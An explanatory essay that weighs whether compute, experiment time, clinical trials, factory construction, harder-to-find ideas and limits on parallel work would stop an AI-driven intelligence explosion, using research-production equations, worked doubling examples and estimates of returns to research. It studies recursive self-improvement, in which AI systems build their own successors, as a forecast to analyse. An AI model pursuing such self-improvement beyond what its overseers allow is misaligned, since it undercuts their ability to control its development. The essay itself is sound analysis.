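# Whether resource, infrastructure and cost limits would stop an AI-driven acceleration of technological progress

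## What is the claimed acceleration, and how could limits stop it?

People have done nearly all of the research behind modern technology, but AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest designs. Some researchers expect such systems to take over all research and engineering. They expect technology to then advance many times faster, because better technology would help produce better AI systems, which would do better research. Others reply that research needs computing power, electricity, money, slow experiments and paying customers as well as ideas, and that replacing human researchers would not remove those other needs.

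Many people who build AI expect it to accelerate technological progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did, because they think AI will automate AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a trend towards AI systems that design and develop their own successors, but adds that this outcome is not inevitable.

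### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good implied but did not state that the process repeats. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

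Besides repetition, the argument requires that thinking be what holds research back. If a machine designs a better chip in an afternoon but the factory takes two years to produce it, faster design would barely shorten the wait for a better machine. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, argues that how hard it is to get faster hardware and better data depends on a system's surroundings as well as its intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects more broadly that the whole idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported.

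Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is good at this. But in the same passage, it attributes large-scale progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. If that is right, a laboratory could automate all of its researchers and still be limited by its equipment. Anthropic thinks chip fabrication or the electricity grid is unlikely to become the constraint, because no capability it can measure has stopped improving. However, the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year, so this trend can't show what would happen if the stock stopped growing.

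### Three claims that need different evidence

"Acceleration" can mean faster progress in AI software, faster progress in technology generally, or faster economic growth. People switch between these meanings without saying so, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Progress in AI software usually means rising *algorithmic efficiency*, which is the fall over time in the computing power (*compute*) needed for a fixed level of AI performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The claim is that AI systems could push this rate far higher even on a fixed stock of chips, which can be called a *software-only loop*. The whole loop can run inside a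 data centre, so the relevant evidence is mostly inside AI companies.

Technology in general may not accelerate as much as AI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists things that AI systems might improve to benefit their successors, including model architectures, search algorithms, chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. A laboratory can test a new architecture on the computers it already has, but a new manufacturing process needs a factory. A vaccine or a battery may need years of trials, and improving it does little to improve AI, so the loop helps only by providing better researchers.

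Economic growth also requires people to buy and use the results. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI software could accelerate while the economy does not. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, in fields such as programming and mathematics where answers are easy to check.

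The economy could instead strengthen the loop, since higher output pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. This result follows from assumptions about how strong the feedback is, and the dispute over limits is largely about those assumptions.

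### The vocabulary, in a bakery

Economists treat research as a kind of production that turns inputs into improvements. A bakery trying to make a better loaf can illustrate most of their terms.

*Research input* (R) is the total effort the bakery puts into the search: the bakers' hours, any software that proposes recipes, and the flour and oven time for trial loaves. In AI, it combines people, equipment and *automated researchers*, which are AI systems that do research or design work people used to do. The *technology level* (A) is the quality of the best recipe so far.

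An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more oven time yields 0.5% more improvements to the recipe, the elasticity is 0.5.

Bakers and ovens are *complements*, because a tenth baker adds almost nothing when there is only one oven. Gas ovens and electric ovens are *substitutes*, because more of one makes up for less of the other. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. A scarce input limits output only when σ is below 1. In the standard formula, with σ at 0.5 and two inputs that start out equally important, an infinite supply of bakers would only double output. The oven is then the *bottleneck*, the input or step that limits output when everything else is plentiful.

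AI companies use compute in three ways. *Training compute* builds a model, *experiment compute* tests research ideas, and *inference compute* runs the finished model. All three can come from the same chips, so a company that uses more inference compute to run automated researchers may have less left for those researchers' experiments.

### A project that is 60% thinking

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, researchers spend 60 days reading, planning, writing code and interpreting results, and 40 days running experiments and getting hold of equipment. If an AI system did the first group of tasks instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it would be only 2.5 times faster.

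Most of that gain comes early. Thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 46 days, and thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to 40.6. At first, a 1% increase in the speed of thought makes the project about 0.6% faster. After the tenfold speed-up, thinking takes up only 6 of the 46 days, and another 1% increase makes the project only about 0.13% faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The maximum gain depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking. A project that was 95% thinking could run up to 20 times faster.

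The ceiling of 2.5 holds only if the other 40 days of the project stay fixed, and they may shrink too. Automated researchers might devise an experiment that takes 10 days instead of 40, and the project would then run ten times faster. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Yet engineers who already had better tools, including better robots, might rebuild the same factory much more quickly.

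### Why full automation need not mean acceleration

The example also treats the project as a one-off. Good's argument is about what happens when each project's result speeds up the next.

The usual name for this is *recursive self-improvement*, and people use it for very different things. In a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill found some writers applying it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth faster than exponential or to a process with no humans in it. Their paper replaces it with narrower terms:

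- *R&D automatability*: AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers do, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.
- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Even if AI could do a job, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in it. And if a company replaced its researchers with AI systems that were exactly as good and cost the same, its research input would not change.

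Even if the AI systems get better as they go, Cunningham and colleagues argue that Good's explosion may not follow, either because ideas become harder to find or because the feedback runs into a bottleneck. Their test uses an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the technology level rises by 1%, counting every route by which better technology helps research. If the elasticity is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows toward zero unless outside inputs grow.

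An invented example shows why the threshold is at 1. Imagine a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where the first doubling of the technology level takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement in absolute terms. If each doubling makes improvements arrive only 1.5 times as fast, the second doubling takes 2/1.5 times as long as the first, or 16 months, and the third takes 21, so progress slows down even with full automation. If improvements arrive 2.5 times as fast, the doublings take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months.

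The possible results of automating research differ in the same way. In this table the technology level doubled every 12 months before automation, and the numbers are again made up.

| Result of automating research | Months taken by each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| No lasting change | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| One-off speed-up | 5, 7, 10, 12, 12 |
| Higher steady growth rate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |

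There would be no lasting change if thinking was never the bottleneck, for instance if the laboratory already had a long queue of untested ideas. With the one-off speed-up, technology gets 14 months ahead of its old path and stays that far ahead. The 60% example could lead to this second outcome, because thinking can become instantaneous only once, and the pace may drift back to what it was if each discovery makes the next one harder.

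A higher steady growth rate is different from acceleration, and it can depend on a continuing supply from outside. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − elasticity) when the elasticity is below 1 and outside inputs grow steadily. Stronger feedback that raises the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore doubles the growth rate. If the supply of new chips and people then stopped growing, progress would fade.

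Acceleration can sustain itself without being an explosion in the strict sense, in which growth reaches infinity by a finite date. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. But if the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4 and 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so growth keeps getting faster but never reaches infinity. Ord shows that the equations economists usually use for this problem leave out such cases.

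### Stop, slow and delay

A limit *stops* the acceleration if it keeps the elasticity at 1 or below, or brings it back to that range before much has changed. It *slows* the acceleration if growth still speeds up, but less steeply. It *delays* the acceleration if the process starts later but then runs as it otherwise would have.

The accelerating laboratory's first doubling takes 12 months and each later one is 20% shorter than the last, so all its doublings fit into 60 months. If a limit stops the acceleration, every doubling takes 12 months. If a limit slows it so that each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, the 60 months become 240. If the laboratory must wait eight years for power stations, it has eight years of ordinary progress before the same 60 months begin. In the second year, a doubling takes 11.4 months in the slowed case and 12 months in the other two. Nobody could detect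 that difference at present, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the method, the size of the models and how much of the development process they count.

Each verdict therefore needs different evidence. "Stop" requires an estimate of how strongly progress feeds back into research, and of whether that feedback weakens as other inputs become scarce. "Slow" depends on how long the steps take and how much time better technology could save, and "delay" on how long it takes to build things. Trammell's analysis shows that a single limit can lead to more than one verdict, depending on how fast researchers get better at dividing work among many workers. If that ability keeps up with the growing number of automated researchers, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than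 their numbers but faster than technology, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An acceleration can also be so weak at first that it looks like a delay. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth may take many decades to show in economies just above the threshold. If each doubling in the doubling example is 1% shorter than the last, a doubling still takes almost 11 months after ten doublings and nearly ten years, and the formula reaches infinity 100 years after the start.

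Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks a real process would reach infinity. He gives a physical reason to doubt that it would, which is that each trip round the loop, from one AI system to its successor, takes time. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, there can be no explosion in the strict sense, however large the improvement on each trip. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long while. Some limit will eventually end any acceleration, and Ord notes that the plateau might be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. It might also be quite close to it. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the parts it can't improve hold back the whole. Cunningham and Whitfill list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

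## Are ideas getting harder to find, and would automated researchers outrun that?

A laboratory with all the chips, power and money it needed could still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in several industries and in the American economy as a whole, and found it in every case.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the percentage by which a technology improves in a year, divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers used to improve a product by 2% a year and the same improvement now takes 200, research productivity has halved. The number of researchers is hard to measure. For the whole economy, the paper estimates it by dividing total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men,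 so that higher pay doesn't count as more research.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but by the time of the study it required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

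Drug development looks even worse, at least until 2010. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). One of their explanations is that a new drug has to beat the old ones, which stay on the market and become cheap. Another is that regulators have become more cautious, which has nothing to do with a shortage of ideas. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, reported that output per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then began to rise. The recovery is small compared with the fall of the previous sixty years, but it shows that the decline was not inevitable.

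### What the fall means

The result depends partly on the choice of benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment from an American think tank, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure, but questions why constant percentage growth should be the standard. Suppose ten researchers raise a crop's yield from 100 to 102 bushels an acre, and years later another ten raise it from 200 to 202. Each group added two bushels, but research productivity as Bloom and his co-authors define it has halved.

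In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed American firms over 46 years and separated two steps that economy-wide figures combine, from researchers to patents and from patents to growth. The number of patents per researcher rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting declined. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, since a change in the law can raise or lower their number even if the research stays the same. But if this account is right, the economy-wide figures make research look less productive than it is. Automated researchers would then produce more ideas than those figures imply, but might do little about whatever else is holding growth back.

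Researchers also dispute whether discoveries have become less important. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. By that measure, the average paper became more than 90% less disruptive between 1945 and 2010. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced most of the decline to a flaw in the data. Papers with no recorded references automatically get the highest possible score, and such papers are more common in the early years. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains when they correct for this. Either way, the measure doesn't show how many researchers the next improvement will take, and a long series of undisruptive improvements can add up to very fast progress, as it has in chips.

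### The research equation

Whether automated researchers could outrun the growing difficulty depends on how quickly it grows compared with their numbers. Economists usually study this with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the technology level, and Ȧ is how much it improves per year.
- R is research input.
- δ is a constant that sets the units.
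- λ measures the gain from adding researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. If it is below 1 they make fewer than that, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how much harder research gets as the technology advances. If β is 0, the same team can deliver the same percentage growth forever.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ R^λ / A^β. For the American economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimate that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1. Each time the technology level doubles, keeping the same growth rate then takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research.

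When people do the research, R comes from outside the equation. If growth is steady, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the *returns to research*:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

The parameter r is the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Dividing the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input gives a rough estimate of it. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27.

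Automation turns R into a consequence of A. In a software-only loop, A is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

Ȧ/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

The exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as the technology improves, only if λ is greater than β. Fully automated research therefore produces self-sustaining acceleration only if r = λ/β is above 1. This is equivalent to the threshold in the previous section, because the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the technology level is 1 + λ − β.

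Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 2, the second doubling requires four times as much research as the first, but there are only twice as many automated researchers to do it, so it takes two years. The next two take four and eight years. Here r is 0.5, and progress slows even with full automation.

If β is 0.5, so that r is 2, the second doubling requires only 1.41 times as much research as the first. Twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 years, and the next two doublings take 0.5 and 0.35 years. The infinite series of doublings takes a total of 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite technology level.

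Ideas get harder to find in both of these cases, because β is positive in both. So the finding of Bloom and colleagues does not by itself rule out an acceleration, and their most famous example actually points the other way. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which makes r about 5. (Chip progress didn't run away because a better chip does not turn into more chip researchers. People had to hire them.)

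The equation also resolves the objection about benchmarks. When λ is 1, a β of exactly 1 means that each researcher adds the same absolute amount however advanced the technology is, as in the two-bushel example. So when λ is 1, automated research accelerates if a researcher's absolute contribution rises over time, even if the percentage contribution falls.

### How well can anyone measure r?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the equation to the same American data with a method that allows for random fluctuations. They got an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom's β implies, but they doubt that the data support either figure. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily (with a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not statistically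 rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect on productivity. Nearly all economists believe that research drives growth, but the evidence for that has to come from outside these data. If λ is assumed to be positive, the estimate of r becomes much more precise, with a standard error of 0.056.

They also say that no statistical method can settle whose work counts as research input. For a chess program, the count could include only the few people who write leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in R means a lower r.

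*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates for AI from several kinds of software. Most come from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and his co-authors worked. The table compares them with the estimates for the whole economy and for computer hardware.

| What improved | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
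| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over the long run | about 7 |

Software looks much better than the economy as a whole. The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to AI, but its range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values on both sides of the threshold. According to Eth and Davidson, unpublished work at Epoch suggested that r for language models is at least as high.

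Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates of r, most of which measure only how efficiently developers can train a model. Better ways to use a trained model, such as giving it tools or fine-tuning it for a task, multiply those gains, and the two think this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But computing power was also growing throughout the historical data, and it would not grow in a software-only loop, so they reduce the range to 0.5 to 2.

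These adjustments are judgement calls, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold. The ends of the final range happen to match the two worked cases, one in which progress slows down and one in which it accelerates. Eth and Davidson conclude that an acceleration on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way, which seems about right given that range.

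More surprisingly, they find that progress could be fast even if r is below 1. They assume that automation first cuts the software's doubling time to a month, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If r is 0.7, each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, the first five doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

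### How fast is AI software improving?

Any estimate of r for AI needs a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, and there is no agreed figure. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Epoch estimated that the compute needed halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling of efficiency every six months, or a fourfold gain a year. Progress in software outside AI is much less regular. In a survey of many families of algorithms, nearly half had barely improved on large problems over several decades.

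Most of the more recent estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect fall between about 3x and 10x a year. The lower figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and the higher one covers the whole process of building a model.

Cunningham and his co-authors use 3 as the yearly gain. They estimate that research input also triples each year, because both the staff of the leading AI companies and the stock of chips have grown at about that rate. Growth rates here are logarithms, so r is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 3. Their estimates give an r of 1, exactly on the threshold. The next table repeats the calculation with the other estimates of the yearly gain.

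| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Gain per year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, average | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from doubling to tripling each year. If total research input only doubled each year rather than tripled, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6 instead of 1. Studies also differ in what they count as input. Epoch's image-recognition estimate counts only researchers, while Cunningham and his co-authors also count the chips used for experiments. If extra chips contributed to past progress, an estimate that counts only researchers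 attributes too much of that progress to researchers and overstates r.

### Why an r near 1 settles little

The practical difference between values of r just above and just below 1 is also smaller at first than the word "threshold" suggests. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. A thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, takes a little over 14 months if r is 0.9 and just under eight if r is 1.1. The gap is clear by the tenth doubling, which takes two months in the slower case and 17 days in the faster one.

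The threshold may not be 1 either, because that value assumes R rises in step with A. In the condition that Cunningham and his co-authors derive, r multiplied by the percentage by which research input rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% must exceed 1. If research input rises by only 0.5%, perhaps because experiments need chips that the loop can't supply, r has to exceed 2. If better algorithms also make each automated researcher more capable, research input could rise by 1.5%, and an r of 0.67 would be enough. A measured r of 1 is therefore compatible with acceleration only in the second case.

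There are good reasons to think r would be lower in an automated laboratory than it was in the past. When computing power grows, researchers can look for algorithms that work only at previously unreachable scales, and the first improvements at each new scale may be easy to find. With a fixed stock of chips, these easy improvements would run out. Also, r falls to zero as researchers approach the best possible software for a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. They point out that developers will probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be a lot of inefficiency left to remove. That's a reasonable argument that the limit is distant, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall on the way there.

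Past estimates of r could also be too low. When a field expands quickly, the people it hires later may be less productive than those it started with. Headcount then grows faster than real research input, so dividing by headcount understates r. Automated researchers would not have this problem, since each new copy would be as good as the last.

Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine how fast the process runs, because r is the ratio of λ to β, and different values of the two can give the same r. An r of 2 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, as in the worked case, where all the doublings fit into 3.4 years. It could also come from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.2. Each doubling would then take 87% as long as the one before, and if the first doubling again took a year, the whole series would take 7.7 years. Historical data can hardly distinguish these two cases.

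Automation would expand the research workforce abruptly. A company might go from a thousand researchers to the equivalent of a hundred thousand within months, and the immediate effect on the speed of research would depend only on λ. Research would go 100 times faster if λ were 1, but only about six times faster if λ were 0.4, which would mean that researchers working side by side get in each other's way a good deal.

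## Which steps of research and design take time however fast the thinking is?

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace of research, because many of them would be waiting. Cells take days to grow, patients take months to recover, and a factory can't make chips until it is built. The share of a project spent waiting varies a lot between fields.

### A drug and a chip, from idea to use

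Discovering and developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Trained Immunity*, a guide to the process. Researchers choose a biological target, such as a protein that drives a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule on cells and animals, then on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for an effect and a suitable dose, and Phase III uses a larger group to compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

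The trial and approval times in the table below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The first row is a rough estimate.

| Step | Typical time | What fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal tests | about 4 years | Thinking, making molecules, growing cells, watching animals |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Recruiting volunteers, raising the dose in stages |
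| Phase II | 3.6 years | Recruiting patients, treating them, waiting for an effect |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | The same, with many more patients |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Regulators checking the evidence |

Most of the thinking is in the first row. If AI did everything in that row instantly, including the experiments, a 14.5-year project would still take 10.5 years, so it would be only 1.4 times faster.

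Trials have not been getting shorter either. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025.

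Some of those ten years are thinking time. Between trials, companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and plan the next study, which automated researchers could presumably do in days. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Automated researchers could also help hospitals find suitable patients, but the small number of people with a rare disease would still limit how fast a trial could recruit.

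Faster thinking could save much more time in developing a computer chip. Engineers typically spend two or three years designing an advanced processor, and they check nearly all of it in simulation before manufacturing begins. The first test chips then take three to five months to make, because each silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, most of them in sequence. Testing the chips and fixing faults can take most of another year. If the design took no time, a project of about three and a half years would take a little over one year.

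A new manufacturing process may also need a new factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on AI software partly because of such delays.

Long projects can still deliver frequent results. Each generation of Nvidia's AI chips takes several years to develop, but the company releases a new one about once a year because its teams work on overlapping schedules. Similarly, companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials next year, and there were enough patients, ten times as many drugs might reach the market a decade later. In that case the trials would delay the acceleration without reducing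 it.

Projects can't run in parallel if each needs the result of the one before. Ten experiments that each last a year take one year in total if they are independent, but ten years if each depends on the last, however many researchers are available. So the length of a drug trial matters less to the eventual pace of progress than the number of trials that have to happen in sequence.

### Kelly's "thinkism" and Amodei's reply

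*Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argues that experiments take time however intelligent the researchers are. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thinking about it. He argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take "calendar time". He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

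Kelly argues that although computer simulations of the cell can run quickly, researchers must check them against real cells, which are slower. He expects a very capable AI system to speed up science significantly, but he rejects the idea that the discoveries would arrive within days.

As a typical example of thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI system solves the problem of protein folding within hours. Later progress on the problem has supported both sides. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. But DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. The experiments were necessary, as Kelly said, but researchers now need far fewer new ones.

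Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much acceleration would remain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine would add, and he proposes asking the same about intelligence. His list of what would hold such systems back has five entries:

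- The outside world moves at a limited speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, however clever the forecaster.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

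Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time, for instance by finding a cell test to replace an animal test. For biology and medicine, he guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up.

Amodei bases this on how biology's most important discoveries came about. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, happen about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers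 could pursue many at once.

He is open to a speed-up of 100 times or more over a decade, but doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because researchers would have to get too many things right on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments.

Amodei stresses that these are informed guesses, and the tenfold figure also depends on much faster clinical trials. At today's pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of his 5-to-10-year period would only just reach patients by the end. He expects this to take about a year per drug instead, mainly because better drugs would be easier to test.

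### Dividing the work

Trammell studies what limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. A second identical bread factory doubles the output of bread, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Doubling the researchers therefore helps only if someone can divide the problem into different tasks, have people work on them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the parallelization technology.

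He identifies two obstacles for AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. The second is coordination. A million automated researchers need a million different useful things to do, and they have to learn from each other's results.

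A hypothetical laboratory shows how this affects acceleration. Its technology level takes 12 months to double the first time. Each doubling requires twice as much research as the previous one, but also gives the laboratory 2.8 times as many automated researchers.

| Growth, per doubling of technology, in how many researchers can usefully work at once | Months taken by successive doublings | Result in Trammell's terms |
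|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times or more | 12, 8.6, 6.1, 4.4 | The usual explosion |
| 2.4 times | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 | A slower explosion |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady growth without acceleration |

If the number grew less than twofold, each doubling would take longer than the last. The laboratory would have more researchers than ever, but most of them would have nothing useful to do.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessors know. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off jump in how many can work together, but his three cases depend on how fast that number keeps rising afterwards. He also points out that automation could help in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for example by giving each one better judgement about which experiments to run.

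Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. This would show how many agents can usefully work on such a task today. Someone would have to repeat the test as coordination tools improve to find out whether that limit rises quickly enough.

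### What crash programmes could and couldn't buy

The evidence is better on how much time people can buy with money. *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his co-authors, found that it was expensive for American firms to finish innovations faster. Samuel Graves reviewed work of this kind in 1989 and estimated that each 1% of time saved raised costs by roughly 1% to 2%.

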